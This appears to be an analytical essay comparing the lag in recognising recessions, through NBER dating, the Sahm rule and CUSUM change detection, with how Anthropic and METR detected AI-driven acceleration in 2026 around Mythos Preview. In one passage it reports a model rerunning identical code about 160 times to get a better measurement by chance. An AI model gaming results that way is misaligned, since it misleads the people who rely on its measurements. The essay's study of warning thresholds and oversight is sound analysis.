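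The 2007 documents point to a more specific weakness in the forecasters' models, which assumed that the banking system would keep working. The Federal Reserve Board's staff had considered what would happen if house prices fell by 15 percent over two years rather than 6 percent. Even after doubling the usual effect on consumer spending, they estimated that this would lower growth in 2008 by only 0.35 percentage points. The staff had thought of roughly the right event, but as the New York Fed noted at the time, their calculation left out any disruption to financial markets.

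Forecasters judged how wrong they might be by their errors during the Great Moderation, the period of unusually steady American growth that began in the mid-1980s. Ng and Tambalotti (2012), in *The Great Moderation, Forecast Uncertainty, and the Great Recession*, tried to measure how much this calm had contributed to making the recession look nearly impossible. Two decades of good forecasts had made forecasters confident even about conditions that those decades had not included. Potter considers this complacency the biggest failure.

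Some recessions are caused by events that almost nobody could have predicted. Nobody forecasting in April 2019 could have known about the pandemic, and hardly anyone in early 1990 expected Iraq to invade Kuwait. To test how much such surprises explain forecasters' poor record, An and colleagues left out recessions that followed a currency or debt crisis. The forecasts for the remaining recessions were just as bad. This suggests that those two kinds of crisis don't explain the poor record, but it is a weak test of whether surprises in general do, because wars, epidemics and bank failures stayed in the sample. The yield curve is better evidence that surprise is only part of the explanation, because at least some of the time it was a usable public warning that forecasters gave too little weight.

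Finally, a forecast of recession can prompt policymakers to prevent it. Sumner compares economists to engineers, who are supposed to mend a bridge, not predict the date of its collapse. He argues that the Fed would usually prevent a recession it could see coming, so the recessions that do happen are the ones nobody saw. An and colleagues counted only eight false alarms in April of the year before, fewer than one might expect if the Fed often prevented recessions that had been forecast. But forecasters allow for the Fed's response in advance, so a recession that everyone expects it to prevent may never appear in a forecast. Stockton's December forecast, for example, already assumed further cuts in interest rates.

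The two American cases give little support to the idea. By January 2008 the Fed had cut interest rates by a percentage point in four months, and the recession came anyway. In 2022 and 2023 it raised rates from near zero to more than 5 percent while economists were predicting a recession, and the economy kept growing.

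## How late a change of trend is recognised

Economists who fail to predict a recession may still recognise it soon after it starts. Early recognition would also be useful to an AI company, which can rewrite its plans once it knows the pace of progress has doubled, even if nobody predicted the change. The recognition lag is the time between a change of trend and when observers establish that it happened.

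Recognising a change should be easier than predicting it, because the evidence already exists, but it can still take a long time. In August 2008, the eighth month of the Great Recession, the economist Edward Leamer circulated a paper arguing that there was no chance the American economy was in recession. *Learning to Detect Recessions from Pseudo-out-of-sample Tests* (Michaillat, 2025) reports that Leamer mocked the investor Warren Buffett for thinking otherwise.

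### When the official announcement comes

The National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) dates a recession from the peak, the last month before economic activity starts to fall. The dates in the table come from the NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Procedure*.

| Peak | Announcement of the peak | Months between them |
|---|---|---|
| January 1980 | June 3, 1980 | 5 |
| July 1981 | January 6, 1982 | 6 |
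| July 1990 | April 25, 1991 | 9 |
| March 2001 | November 26, 2001 | 8 |
| December 2007 | December 1, 2008 | 12 |
| February 2020 | June 8, 2020 | 4 |

The National Bureau of Economic Research's dating committee has announced US recessions an average of 7.3 months after they began. The 1990 and 2020 recessions were already over when the committee announced them, and the 2001 recession ended in the month it was announced.

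The committee waits on purpose because its dates become the official record. The Harvard economist Jeffrey Frankel writes that its priority is "not to be the fastest, but to be definitive", and it has not changed a date since it was founded in 1978. Before announcing a peak, it wants to be sure that the fall in activity is already large enough to count as a recession. The NBER's *Business Cycle Dating* explains that even if activity started rising the next day, the committee would treat the rise as a new expansion and would not have to withdraw the recession.

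The committee takes even longer to announce that a recession has ended. For the six recessions since 1980, that lag was between 8 and 21 months and averaged 15. In July 2003, for example, the committee announced that the 2001 recession had ended 20 months earlier. The ends of recessions are arguably the more relevant cases for AI, because they are changes to faster growth.

### Why the first figures can mislead

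Part of any recognition lag comes from waiting for data. The US government publishes each month's unemployment rate in the first week of the next month, but most of the monthly series the committee follows take one to two months to appear. The first estimate of GDP comes out about a month after the quarter ends. If a recession starts on January 1, the first GDP figure to cover any of it comes out in late April.

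The first figure may also be wrong. Michaillat cites the economist James Hamilton's example of the 2001 recession. In January 2002, the published GDP figures gave no clear sign of a recession. By the end of that year, revised figures showed that output had fallen for three quarters in a row. After further revisions, the NBER now says that the recession did not include even two consecutive quarters of falling GDP.

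A revision can also remove a recession that seemed to have happened. The first official figures showed US output falling in both of the first two quarters of 2022, which most other countries would count as a recession. In September 2024 a revision turned the second fall into growth, and Frankel took this as confirmation that there had been no recession. Anyone relying on GDP alone would have believed for two years that output fell in the second quarter. When METR changed its tasks in January 2026, it revised AI's record in a similar way.

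Some rules for spotting recessions work well with unrevised figures. *Recession Detection Using Real Time GDP Data* (Sikand and Zhang, 2026) combined thousands of ways of processing first-release GDP figures with 2,500 alarm thresholds, and found 137,457 combinations that would have caught all 12 US recessions between 1947 and 2021 without a false alarm. The two selected combinations signalled a recession about three months after it began, on average.

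That perfect record is weak evidence that any one of the rules will detect the next recession, because Sikand and Zhang chose them after seeing all 12 recessions. Many other rules fit the same recessions perfectly. The selected rules correctly gave no signal between 2022 and 2025, but those years contained no recession to detect.

### The Sahm rule

The economist Claudia Sahm proposed a simpler rule in 2019, as a trigger for automatic payments to households. It uses only the unemployment rate, so revisions hardly affect it. If u(t) is the unemployment rate in month t, the rule first takes a three-month average,

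m(t) = [u(t) + u(t−1) + u(t−2)] / 3,

and signals a recession when

m(t) − min[m(t−1), …, m(t−12)] ≥ 0.5 percentage points.

The averaging smooths out unusual months. The second step compares the latest average with its lowest value in the previous year, so the rule responds to a rise in unemployment whatever its starting level.

Michaillat and Saez (2024), in *Has the Recession Started?*, applied the rule to the nine US recessions from 1960 to 2020. It detected all nine, on average 2.1 months after they started, and gave no false alarms up to 2022. The longest delay was six months, for the recession that began in December 1973. A later count by the same two economists gives an average delay of 2.7 months and a longest delay of seven. Publication adds as much as another month.

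The rule's first clear false alarm since 1960 came in 2024. Unemployment had risen from 3.4 percent in April 2023 to 4.3 percent in July 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Sahm Rule Trigger* (2024). The July reading was 0.53 in FRED's *Real-time Sahm Rule Recession Indicator (SAHMREALTIME)* series (Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis). Rounding the official unemployment rate to one decimal place was enough to affect the signal. With unrounded figures, Michaillat and Saez get 0.49 for July and 0.54 for August.

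Sahm doubted the signal. A few days before it came, she told Fortune (2024) that her rule was probably overstating the weakness of the labour market, because the pandemic and immigration had changed the supply of workers. When more people start looking for work, unemployment can rise without anyone losing a job. *This recession indicator is flashing red* (Daniel, 2024) reports that on the day of the signal she was not concerned that a recession was under way. She was right that there was no recession. The indicator had fallen to 0.27 by February 2025, according to FRED, and the NBER still lists February 2020 as the latest business-cycle peak.

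The rule does worse outside the United States. It finds only 4 of 11 recessions in Japan, according to *Recession Detection in Japan using Labor Market Data* (2026). The OECD's *Can we predict recessions using only unemployment data* (2026) also finds that the rule's performance varies considerably between countries, even when the rule is extended, and recommends adapting such indicators to local conditions. The limit of half a percentage point fits American unemployment since 1960, and there is little reason to expect it to work for a different series.

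### Markov-switching models

A Markov-switching model treats the economy as being in one of two states, expansion or recession, and estimates the probability of each from the data. Hamilton's *The Econbrowser Recession Indicator Index* describes a version that uses only GDP. In this version, growth averages 3.9 percent a year in an expansion and −1.5 percent in a recession, with a standard deviation of 3.2 percentage points in both. An expansion has a 94 percent chance of continuing into the next quarter, and a recession has a 70 percent chance.

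Bayes' rule updates the probability of recession with each new growth figure. Suppose we know the economy was expanding last quarter, and output then shrinks at a rate of 1.5 percent, the average for a recession. The probability of recession rises from 6 percent to only 20 percent, because expansions also have bad quarters. After a second such quarter the probability is 49 percent, and after a third it is 71 percent.

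Hamilton judges each quarter only after the next quarter's first GDP figure comes out, partly because early figures are so unreliable. He calls a recession when its probability passes 67 percent. In this example he would call it with the third quarter's figures, about ten months after the recession began.

The next table gives the delay after each peak, in months. Michaillat and Saez calculated the dates for the Sahm rule, which do not allow for publication delays. Since 2005, Hamilton has published his index as new data arrive. He simulated the earlier calls using the figures available at the time.

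| Peak | NBER | Sahm rule | Hamilton's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1980 | 5 | 1 | −2 |
| July 1981 | 6 | 4 | 7 |
| July 1990 | 9 | 3 | 7 |
| March 2001 | 8 | 3 | 11 |
| December 2007 | 12 | 2 | 13 |
| February 2020 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Average | 7.3 | 2.3 | 6.8 |

The index has no false alarms on this list, unless the November 1979 call counts as one because it came two months before the peak. But the index is hardly faster than the committee, and it was slower to call both recessions that have begun since Hamilton started publishing it.

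Other versions of the model use monthly data. Chauvet and Piger, in *Identifying Business Cycle Turning Points in Real Time*, simulated one over 40 years and found that it consistently signalled turning points before the NBER announced them, with few false alarms. In the Great Recession, a version that used four monthly indicators signalled the recession in January 2009, a month after the NBER's announcement. A simulation can use the data as first published, but the people who design the model already know what happened next.

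Michaillat built 95,832 recession indicators from unemployment and job vacancies, kept the rules that had identified every earlier recession correctly, and compared 34 ways of choosing among them. He tested each method on seven later episodes, using only data from before each one. Choosing the rules with the earliest warnings worked worst, mostly because those rules falsely signalled a recession during the slowdown of 2023 and 2024. About a third of the 1,521 rules with a perfect record through 2021 failed in that slowdown.

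### Why a faster signal costs false alarms

Each of these rules requires a choice about how much evidence is enough. Statisticians have studied this choice for anything from factory machines to internet traffic, and the standard method is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM.

A CUSUM rule keeps a running total of the evidence for a change. After each observation it adds a score, the logarithm of the ratio of the result's likelihood after a change to its likelihood before one. The rule resets the total to zero whenever it falls below zero, and signals a change when it passes a set limit. The scores are negative on average before a change, which keeps the total low, and positive on average afterwards, which makes it climb.

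A lower limit detects a change sooner but causes more false alarms. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which the average of a noisy series rises by a tenth of a standard deviation after 500 observations. With a limit of 2, the rule takes another 60 observations to detect the change. A limit of 1 would be faster, but it sets off a false alarm at observation 112 in the same data.

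For a well-designed rule, the average delay is roughly

delay ≈ ln(T) / I,

where T is the average number of observations between false alarms and I is the information that each observation gives about the change. If results vary around their average in a bell curve with standard deviation σ,

I = (new average − old average)² / (2σ²).

Better statistics cannot shorten this delay much. In 1971 the statistician Gary Lorden proved that, when false alarms are rare, no rule with the same false-alarm rate has a noticeably shorter worst-case delay (recounted in *Beyond boundaries*, 2024).

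Suppose a company's models gain an average of 1 unit of capability between tests, with a standard deviation of 1. The company tests every quarter and will accept one false alarm per 20 tests, or one every five years. The limit is then the natural logarithm of 20, which is about 3.0.

If the pace doubles to 2 units, each test gives (2 − 1)² / 2 = 0.5 units of information, and detection takes about 3.0 / 0.5 = 6 tests, or 18 months. If the pace triples, each test gives (3 − 1)² / 2 = 2 units of information, and detection takes about 1.5 tests, or 4.5 months.

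For a doubling, the score after each test is the measured gain minus 1.5, the midpoint between the old pace of 1 and the new pace of 2. Suppose that after the bend the company measures gains of 2.3, 1.2, 2.9, 1.6, 2.4 and 2.1. The running total is then 0.8, 0.5, 1.9, 2.0, 2.9 and 3.5, and it passes the limit at the sixth test. The six gains average slightly more than 2, so the doubling is clear in hindsight. But after two tests the total is only 0.5, and the company has little reason to believe that anything has changed.

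The formula is an approximation for rare false alarms, and one per 20 tests is too frequent for it to be accurate. *Window-Limited CUSUM for Sequential Change Detection* (2022) puts the relative error on the order of 1/ln(T), which is about a third here. A limit of 3.0 guarantees an average of at least 20 tests between false alarms, but when the rule is set to detect a doubling, the actual average is nearly 120. A company willing to accept one false alarm per 20 tests could set a lower limit and detect a change sooner, as the last column shows.

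| Speed-up factor | Delay by the formula | Delay with exactly one false alarm per 20 tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 72 months | About 20 months |
| 2 | 18 months | About 10 months |
| 3 | 4.5 months | 4 to 5 months |

The formula fails badly for the smallest speed-up, giving a delay of 24 tests, which is longer than the average wait for a false alarm. Still, small speed-ups take much longer to detect in both columns. In the formula, halving the change in pace quadruples the delay.

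A large speed-up is quick to detect, but the models also advance further in each month of delay. At triple the old pace, 4.5 months bring as much progress as 13.5 months used to, which is more than the nine-month safety buffer in the earlier example. At double the pace, ten months bring as much as 20 months used to, and 18 months bring as much as three years. An ordinary capability test may alert the company well before the company can show that the trend has changed.

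In the formula, the delay depends on the logarithm of T, so making false alarms 20 times as rare, from one per 20 tests to one per 400, only doubles the delay. To halve the delay from its level at one per 20, the company would have to accept a false alarm every four or five tests. If each one meant months of unnecessary work on safeguards, staff would soon stop taking the signal seriously.

The company also has to guess how large the bend will be, because the scores depend on that guess. A rule designed to catch a doubling subtracts 1.5 from each gain. If the pace rises only to 1.5, the average score is zero, and the total reaches the limit only by chance. The company must also know the old pace and the usual variation around it, which are hard to estimate from AI's short record.

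### When more data help

Testing more often may not shorten the delay much. Suppose the company in the example tests every month and the variation comes from progress itself, which is faster in some months than in others. The average gain per test is a third of a unit, with a standard deviation of 0.58. Doubling the average gain adds a third of a unit per month, so each monthly test gives a third as much information as a quarterly one. By the formula, detection takes 18 monthly tests instead of 6 quarterly ones, which is 18 months in both cases.

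Monthly tests help more if the variation comes from measurement error and the errors are independent from one test to the next, because they then partly cancel out. Testers who reuse the same tasks and scaffolding are likely to repeat the same errors. Running an unchanged test on an unchanged model ten times would give the company almost no new information about the trend.

More precise tests are a surer way to gain information when measurement error is the problem. If the company halved the standard deviation to 0.5, each quarterly test would give four times as much information about a doubling of the pace. The delay would fall from 18 months to 4.5, which is also how long the noisier test would take to detect a tripling. A second measure of progress, used alongside the original test, would halve the 18-month delay to nine months if it were equally informative and its errors were unrelated.

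Michaillat and Saez tried the second approach on recessions by adding job vacancies to the Sahm rule. Vacancies fall when a recession starts, and the government now counts them in a survey of firms, separate from the household survey that measures unemployment. Their rule signals a recession only when unemployment has risen and vacancies have fallen, each by at least 0.3 percentage points.

Requiring both a rise in unemployment and a fall in vacancies makes false alarms less likely and so allows a lower limit, although the second condition should by itself slow the rule down. The Sahm rule's limit cannot safely go below 0.5 percentage points, because its indicator reached about that level in June 2003 without a recession. Vacancies fell much less at the time, so the combined rule avoids this false alarm even with a lower limit. It detected the nine recessions since 1960 an average of 0.8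 months after they began, compared with 2.1 months for the Sahm rule, and had no false alarms up to 2022.

In September 2024, Michaillat and Saez put the chance that the United States was in recession at 48 percent, and thought the recession might have started as early as March. Their rule was wrong in the same way as Sahm's. Unemployment and vacancies come from separate surveys, but both measure the same labour market, and after the pandemic unemployment was rising while vacancies fell from unusually high levels.

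## Thresholds defined by the pace of progress, and the 2026 test of one

For automated AI research, Anthropic and OpenAI have set thresholds for how fast AI is improving as well as for what a model can do. A company can show that it has crossed a threshold for pace only by recognising a bend in the trend, so anything that makes the trend hard to measure also makes the threshold hard to apply. Anthropic's version had its first serious test in 2026.

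### What Anthropic counts as a doubling

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets two conditions. The company must observe or expect overall AI capabilities improving at twice a baseline rate. Automated research or engineering, rather than extra staff, computation or general productivity, must also plausibly have caused much of the doubling, so that further acceleration seems likely.

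To meet Anthropic's threshold, progress has to be twice as fast as both the rate Anthropic would have expected and the fastest rate sustained over at least three model generations without significant help from AI. On the public Epoch Capabilities Index, progress rose from about 8 points a year to about 15 in 2024, before AI could have contributed much. The second baseline would therefore require about 30 points a year, rather than the 16 that would double the earlier rate.

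The first baseline can raise the threshold further. If a large expansion of computation led Anthropic to expect 20 points a year without AI's help, the threshold would be 40. This prevents the company from mistaking the effects of a spending boom for those of automated research, but it makes the threshold depend on a rate that nobody can observe.

A company that waits to observe a doubling gets no warning of it. Acting on an expected doubling could provide some warning, but only if the company can forecast a bend in the trend. Anthropic's answer is to treat the whole threshold as an early warning of something worse. According to Mowshowitz's commentary *Anthropic Risk Report*, which quotes the August 2026 report at length, Anthropic is most concerned about a rise in effective compute of between a thousandfold and ten-billionfold within a year.

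The lower end of that range is closer than it sounds. If effective compute normally grows ninefold a year, a thousandfold year is only

ln 1,000 / ln 9 ≈ 3.1

times the normal pace. If the pace itself kept doubling every year, it would rise from 2 times normal to 3.1 times in about eight months. The estimates of 15- to 20-fold normal growth leave even less room. A thousandfold year would then be 2.3 to 2.6 times the normal pace, and the same steady acceleration would close the gap in between two and a half and just over four months.

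Anthropic would need that time because it plans to have several demanding safeguards in place when its models cross the threshold. These include ambitious security research and logs of all critical AI development, with AI searching the logs for threats and suspicious behaviour. Mowshowitz judged in August that the company was not close to completing these safeguards.

Anthropic has revised the definition twice. The first revision, on April 2, 2026, came five days before it published its assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, and the second, on July 8, came a week before the cut-off date for its August Risk Report. Anthropic described the April changes as mostly clarifications, with some substantive changes. In July it added that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

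The July revision dealt with a case in which AI greatly speeds up research but other sources of progress slow down. Suppose progress would have fallen to 8 points a year without AI, and AI keeps it at 15. AI would be nearly doubling the pace, but the trend line would stay straight and Anthropic would not consider the threshold crossed. It reasons that the two effects might continue to cancel out, so the trend need not accelerate. This is consistent with the aim of catching a feedback loop early. But the company would already depend on AI for almost half its progress, and the pace would jump as soon as the other sources recovered.

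Mowshowitz expects AI companies to change a threshold whenever a model technically crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to take an obviously dangerous model seriously even if it falls short of the threshold. If he is right, a threshold's exact wording matters less than the judgement of the people applying it, and outsiders cannot check that judgement in advance.

### OpenAI's threshold for self-improvement

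OpenAI's 2025 framework has two thresholds for AI that improves AI. A model reaches High if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. It reaches Critical if it is a superhuman research scientist, which OpenAI calls a leading indicator. It also reaches Critical if it causes a generational improvement, like the one from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time such an improvement took in 2024, and sustains that pace for several months. OpenAI calls this second condition a lagging indicator.

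These terms are hard to measure. OpenAI defines a generational improvement only by one example, and it chooses the names of its own models. Nobody can hire an engineer for every researcher to compare the engineers' help with the model's. Anthropic's threshold at least includes a number that can be compared with a capability index.

OpenAI's lagging indicator also comes very late. At five times the old pace, three months bring as much progress as 15 months used to, and OpenAI would want to see several such months before declaring the threshold crossed. Anthropic's twofold threshold should trigger much earlier, but a doubling is harder to distinguish from ordinary variation. In the cumulative-sum model, each test provides 16 times as much information about a fivefold speed-up as about a doubling.

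### The Mythos Preview measurement

Anthropic staff began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on February 24, 2026. On April 7 the company announced the model but withheld it from general release, mainly because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model introduced a new way to monitor for acceleration.

Anthropic needed one because its older tests had stopped working. These were research tasks, such as speeding up the training of a small language model, and a model that failed them was unlikely to speed up AI research. By the time of Mythos Preview, the models had passed almost every mark Anthropic had set. In the training task, a fourfold speed-up counted as four to eight hours of expert work, and Mythos Preview achieved a speed-up of nearly 52-fold. Because the test is now too easy for the model, the score cannot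 show how close the model is to the capability threshold.

The replacement is the Anthropic ECI (AECI), which the company adapted from Epoch AI's index. It uses the same statistical method to place about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks on one scale. Most of the models come from Epoch's public data, and most of the benchmarks are Anthropic's own. Only a few models and benchmarks link the two collections, so AECI scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's.

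To look for a bend, Anthropic takes the best configuration of each of its models and drops any model that did not beat the company's previous top score. It then picks an earlier model as the breakpoint and fits one straight line to the scores before it and another to the scores after it. The slope ratio, which is the later line's slope divided by the earlier line's, estimates the speed-up factor. Anthropic tried each of the three models before Mythos Preview as the breakpoint and got ratios between 1.86 and 4.3.

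The highest ratio came from placing the breakpoint at Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released two months earlier. Growth was 15.7 points a year before that breakpoint and 67.4 after it. But Mythos Preview was the only model after the breakpoint, so the second slope was based on a single step between models.

A single step can produce almost the whole range of ratios. Anthropic later put Mythos Preview 5.8 points above the old trend, which had been rising by 13.6 points a year. That is about 5.1 months of progress. Suppose it was a one-off jump and the underlying pace never changed. If the breakpoint is t months before the jump, a line from there to Mythos Preview has a slope ratio of

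1 + 5.1 / t.

| Time from breakpoint to Mythos Preview | Slope ratio after a one-off jump |
|---|---|
| 2 months | 3.6 |
| 4 months | 2.3 |
| 6 months | 1.9 |

The ratio falls as the breakpoint moves earlier, because the same jump is spread over more time. So a ratio above 2 did not show that the pace of progress had doubled, or even that the trend had bent. Anthropic said it did not know whether the steeper slope would continue with later models.

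The score for Mythos Preview was uncertain, mainly because most benchmarks had become too easy for it. In the index's formula, a one-point gain in capability raises a model's expected score about five times as much on a benchmark where it scores 50 percent as on an equally steep one where it scores 95 percent. Near the ceiling, a large difference in capability between two models can therefore look like noise in their scores. Anthropic estimated the uncertainty by recalculating the index 100 times, each time with a random 80 percent of the benchmarks, and the error bars for Mythos Preview were wide. This method could not account for the harder benchmarks Anthropic lacked.

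Anthropic also removed families of benchmarks and groups of models to see how much the ratio changed. It recalculated the index as it would have stood at each past release, to check whether every new model looked like a break in the trend when it first appeared. The upward bend remained, but its size varied greatly with the data and methods.

Anthropic intended the index mainly to rule out acceleration. It reasoned that if overall progress is not speeding up, AI cannot be speeding it up. This argument is weaker than it seems, because AI's help could be hiding a slowdown elsewhere, as in the case Anthropic excluded from its threshold in July. Once the line bends, the index cannot show why, so the company needs other evidence to find the cause.

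### Why Anthropic found no AI-caused doubling

Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had not crossed its threshold, which it summarised in April as compressing two years of AI progress into one. It relied most on its staff's extensive everyday use of the model, which did not seem close to replacing research scientists and engineers, especially senior ones. In one case, after trying to speed up a piece of code, the model ran about 160 more experiments, most of which reran identical code to get a better measurement by chance.

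In a survey of 18 people, one thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. Another four gave it an even chance of doing so after three months' work on its scaffolding. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it discussed the question with the respondents, as had happened with the previous model, but it did not hold those discussions this time.

That left the upward bend to explain, and Anthropic gave four reasons to think AI had not doubled the pace.

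Anthropic's most direct evidence was that the gains it could identify came from human research. It interviewed the people responsible and confirmed that they had made the advances without significant help from the AI models available at the time. If a few discoveries caused most of the jump, interviews are a sensible way to trace them. But the public cannot check this evidence, because Anthropic gave further details only to external reviewers. Interviews about major advances are also unlikely to reveal how much AI helped through thousands of small tasks.

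Anthropic also pointed out that the slope measures past progress, while the threshold concerns future progress. The slope up to Mythos Preview reflects the work that went into building it, so any help from AI came from earlier models. The effect of Mythos Preview would appear only in its successors. This is correct, but it means the slope could not show whether Mythos Preview had doubled the pace of progress, so it does not support a finding of no doubling. It also means that a company relying on the index would learn that a model had doubled the pace only after the next model arrived.

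The productivity argument was the most quantitative. In another survey, technical staff estimated how much more productive they were with Mythos Preview than without any AI. Their answers varied widely, with a geometric mean of about fourfold. Anthropic argued that progress also depends on computation, so its overall pace had less than doubled. It estimated that doubling the pace would require about a 40-fold productivity gain, roughly ten times what staff reported.

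If progress rises as a fixed power of productivity, Anthropic's estimate implies an exponent of

ln 2 / ln 40 ≈ 0.19,

and a fourfold gain in productivity would speed up progress by a factor of only 4^0.19, or about 1.3. But Cotra's later estimate was that a doubling would take only four to nine times as much effective research labour. On her figures, a fourfold gain would already be at the edge of a doubling. The two estimates are not of quite the same thing, since being four times faster at individual tasks adds less to research than having four times as many researchers. Still, the conclusion depends heavily on an exponent that nobody has measured well, and on people's impressions of their own speed.

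Finally, Anthropic followed up several early claims that Mythos Preview had made a major research contribution on its own. In each case the contribution was real but smaller than it first seemed, or of a different kind. Sometimes the model had reliably carried out an approach that a human had specified. This is useful evidence against exaggerated claims, but as Anthropic acknowledged, it checked only positive claims. It would have missed important contributions that nobody had noticed.

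Together, the interviews and the productivity estimate make it fairly unlikely that AI had doubled Anthropic's pace by April, but neither provides much evidence about the models Mythos Preview was already helping to build. Anthropic was less confident in its conclusion than it had been for any earlier model.

### The models that followed

Later models should have stayed well above the old trend whether Mythos Preview was a one-off jump or the start of a bend. Anthropic's next public data point, in the system card for Claude Opus 4.7, seemed to fit neither explanation. It was only 1.0 point above the old trend, less than a month of progress, compared with 5.8 points for Mythos Preview.

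This did not make Mythos Preview an outlier. Opus and Mythos are separate series of models, with Mythos the more capable. Opus 4.7 did not raise Anthropic's top score, and under the company's procedure it would not enter the fit. Its result does show that whatever produced the jump had not yet improved the Opus models by the same amount. According to Mowshowitz, the pattern was similar in August, with the Opus models on the extrapolated line and the Mythos models several months ahead of it.

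By then Anthropic also had a stronger model that outsiders could not test. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic called it Model 2 and had no plans to release it. Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead on the AECI, or a little over a month of progress at the old pace. Anthropic said it was somewhat more capable than its predecessor, Mythos 5, but that the gain was smaller than the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview.

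The gain was larger on CoBench, a test closer to actual AI research. CoBench measures how often a model can find the root cause of problems that Anthropic had already solved internally.

| Model | CoBench score |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 54.8 percent |
| Mythos 5 | 50.3 percent |
| Model 2 | 62.8 percent |
| Anthropic's estimate for a model that could replace its research staff | 85 percent |

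Anthropic had removed the problems that Mythos Preview could reliably solve, which should have favoured the later models. Mythos 5 still scored lower than Mythos Preview, so the test is probably too noisy or too narrow to estimate the pace well from three models. But Model 2's gain over Mythos 5 was more than a quarter of the gap between 50.3 and 85 percent. Mowshowitz guesses that Anthropic built Model 2 for internal work and did not give it all the general skills that raise an AECI score.

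If so, the index can miss the gains Anthropic most needs to detect. A model can get better at AI research without scoring much higher on a general index, and the effect of that improvement will appear on the index only later, when the models it helped build are finished.

### What Anthropic reported in August

Anthropic published its Risk Report on August 14, covering models it had in use by July 15. Claude was writing a large majority of the code merged into the company's production software, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic reported that its research was significantly faster as a result, but not yet twice as fast. Its clearest tests no longer registered improvements, and it was less confident than before that it had stayed below the threshold. It rated the risk from automated research as low.

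Anthropic was less sure in the fuller version it gave METR privately, which Brinsa (2026) describes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. Its central estimate of the speed-up was just below two, and it thought the true figure was more likely to be lower than higher. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to readers than "less than two".

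METR was right about the wording. Over a year, the difference between 1.97 and 2 amounts to 11 days of progress at the old pace, and no measure of AI progress is that precise. A threshold needs a cut-off somewhere, but a company that reports only which side it is on hides how close it is. The public wording was accurate as a central estimate, but it left out that distance, which readers most needed to know.

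### Whether the September account conflicts

In September, Anthropic's chief executive wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer. He attributed this mainly to AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI. Only a month earlier, Anthropic had reported that AI was not yet doubling the pace of the company's research.

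The two statements can both be true. The August report covered the period up to July 15, while Amodei could draw on another two months. He was also writing about the industry as a whole, and he gave no number. A speed-up of 1.9 would be drastic by ordinary standards but still fall short of Anthropic's threshold. The private version of the report shows that much of the company's apparent change of mind was a difference in disclosure, although readers of the public version could reasonably have thought the change was real.

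It is harder to say when the speed-up began. Amodei dates it to about summer. METR's November assessment found that the pace had roughly doubled, mostly because of AI, compared with a baseline of March 2024 to October 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives METR's uncertainty range as about 1.3 to 3. Yet Anthropic had concluded in April that AI did not cause the jump seen in Mythos Preview, the largest visible one since October 2025.

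A rough calculation suggests that these findings are compatible. The AECI would rise 13.6 points in a year at the old pace and 27.2 at double the pace. Mythos Preview's jump accounts for 5.8 of the 13.6 extra points. If human research produced all of that jump and AI produced the rest of the extra points, AI would be responsible for 57 percent of the speed-up. That is still a majority, and most of it would have come after Mythos Preview. METR used more evidence than this one index, so the calculation shows only that the findings need not contradict each other.

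They would also be consistent with each other if progress had accelerated gradually. A small change in late 2025 could have been undetectable at the time and obvious by the following summer, and observers using different standards would date it differently.

### How long recognition took

The dates below show how the same period looked to Anthropic and METR as it unfolded.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
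| October 2025 | The faster period begins, in METR's later comparison |
| February 24, 2026 | Anthropic staff start using Mythos Preview |
| April 7 | Anthropic reports an upward bend and attributes it to human research |
| May 8 | METR reviews Anthropic's February Risk Report |
| July 15 | Cut-off date for the August Risk Report |
| August 14 | Anthropic reports that AI is speeding up its research, but by less than a factor of two |
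| September | Amodei writes that progress has been drastically faster since about summer |
| Early November | Anthropic tells investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| November 5 | METR estimates that the pace has roughly doubled |

Outside review lagged behind the models. METR's May review covered Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models. By the time METR published it, Anthropic had been using Mythos Preview for more than ten weeks, and the public had known about that model for a month.

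METR agreed that the risk of an Anthropic model automating research and causing a catastrophe was very low. But it found the evidence in the February report inadequate, and would probably have disagreed if it had relied on that evidence alone. It objected that the staff survey was small, that the answer options were coarse, and that Anthropic had counted one missing response as a negative one. It also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before being able to fully automate it.

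METR accepted the conclusion because of evidence that emerged after Opus 4.6 was released. METR's own tests suggested that the model could not automate research, and nobody had publicly reported it doing so. Although waiting for such evidence is a reliable way to judge an old model, it cannot give early warning about a new one, so METR asked Anthropic to report more leading indicators.

In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, this time from the models of July 15. But it thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

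If they had, the public learned of the possibility at least 16 weeks late, and at double the old pace, those weeks brought as much progress as seven months used to. Measurement took only a small part of that time. Anthropic had already acknowledged in a private report in August, a month after the cut-off date, that the threshold might have been crossed, and METR published its review 12 weeks later. If the doubling dates back to October 2025, the lag was about a year, and most of it came before Anthropic had any clear sign that AI was the cause.

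Observers still disagreed in November about whether the threshold had been crossed. Cotra concluded from METR's assessment and Anthropic's definition that it had. Anthropic had told investors that week only that this might happen imminently. The policy counts expected doublings as well as observed ones, so the difference between these positions is small and depends on whether Anthropic expects something it says "may" happen.

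Outsiders cannot settle the question from the published evidence. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other companies speed up their AI development. METR could share its broad conclusions about risk, and it listed what it could not discuss. But it reported that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were uncertain how to read it.

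## What the recession record implies for AI warning time

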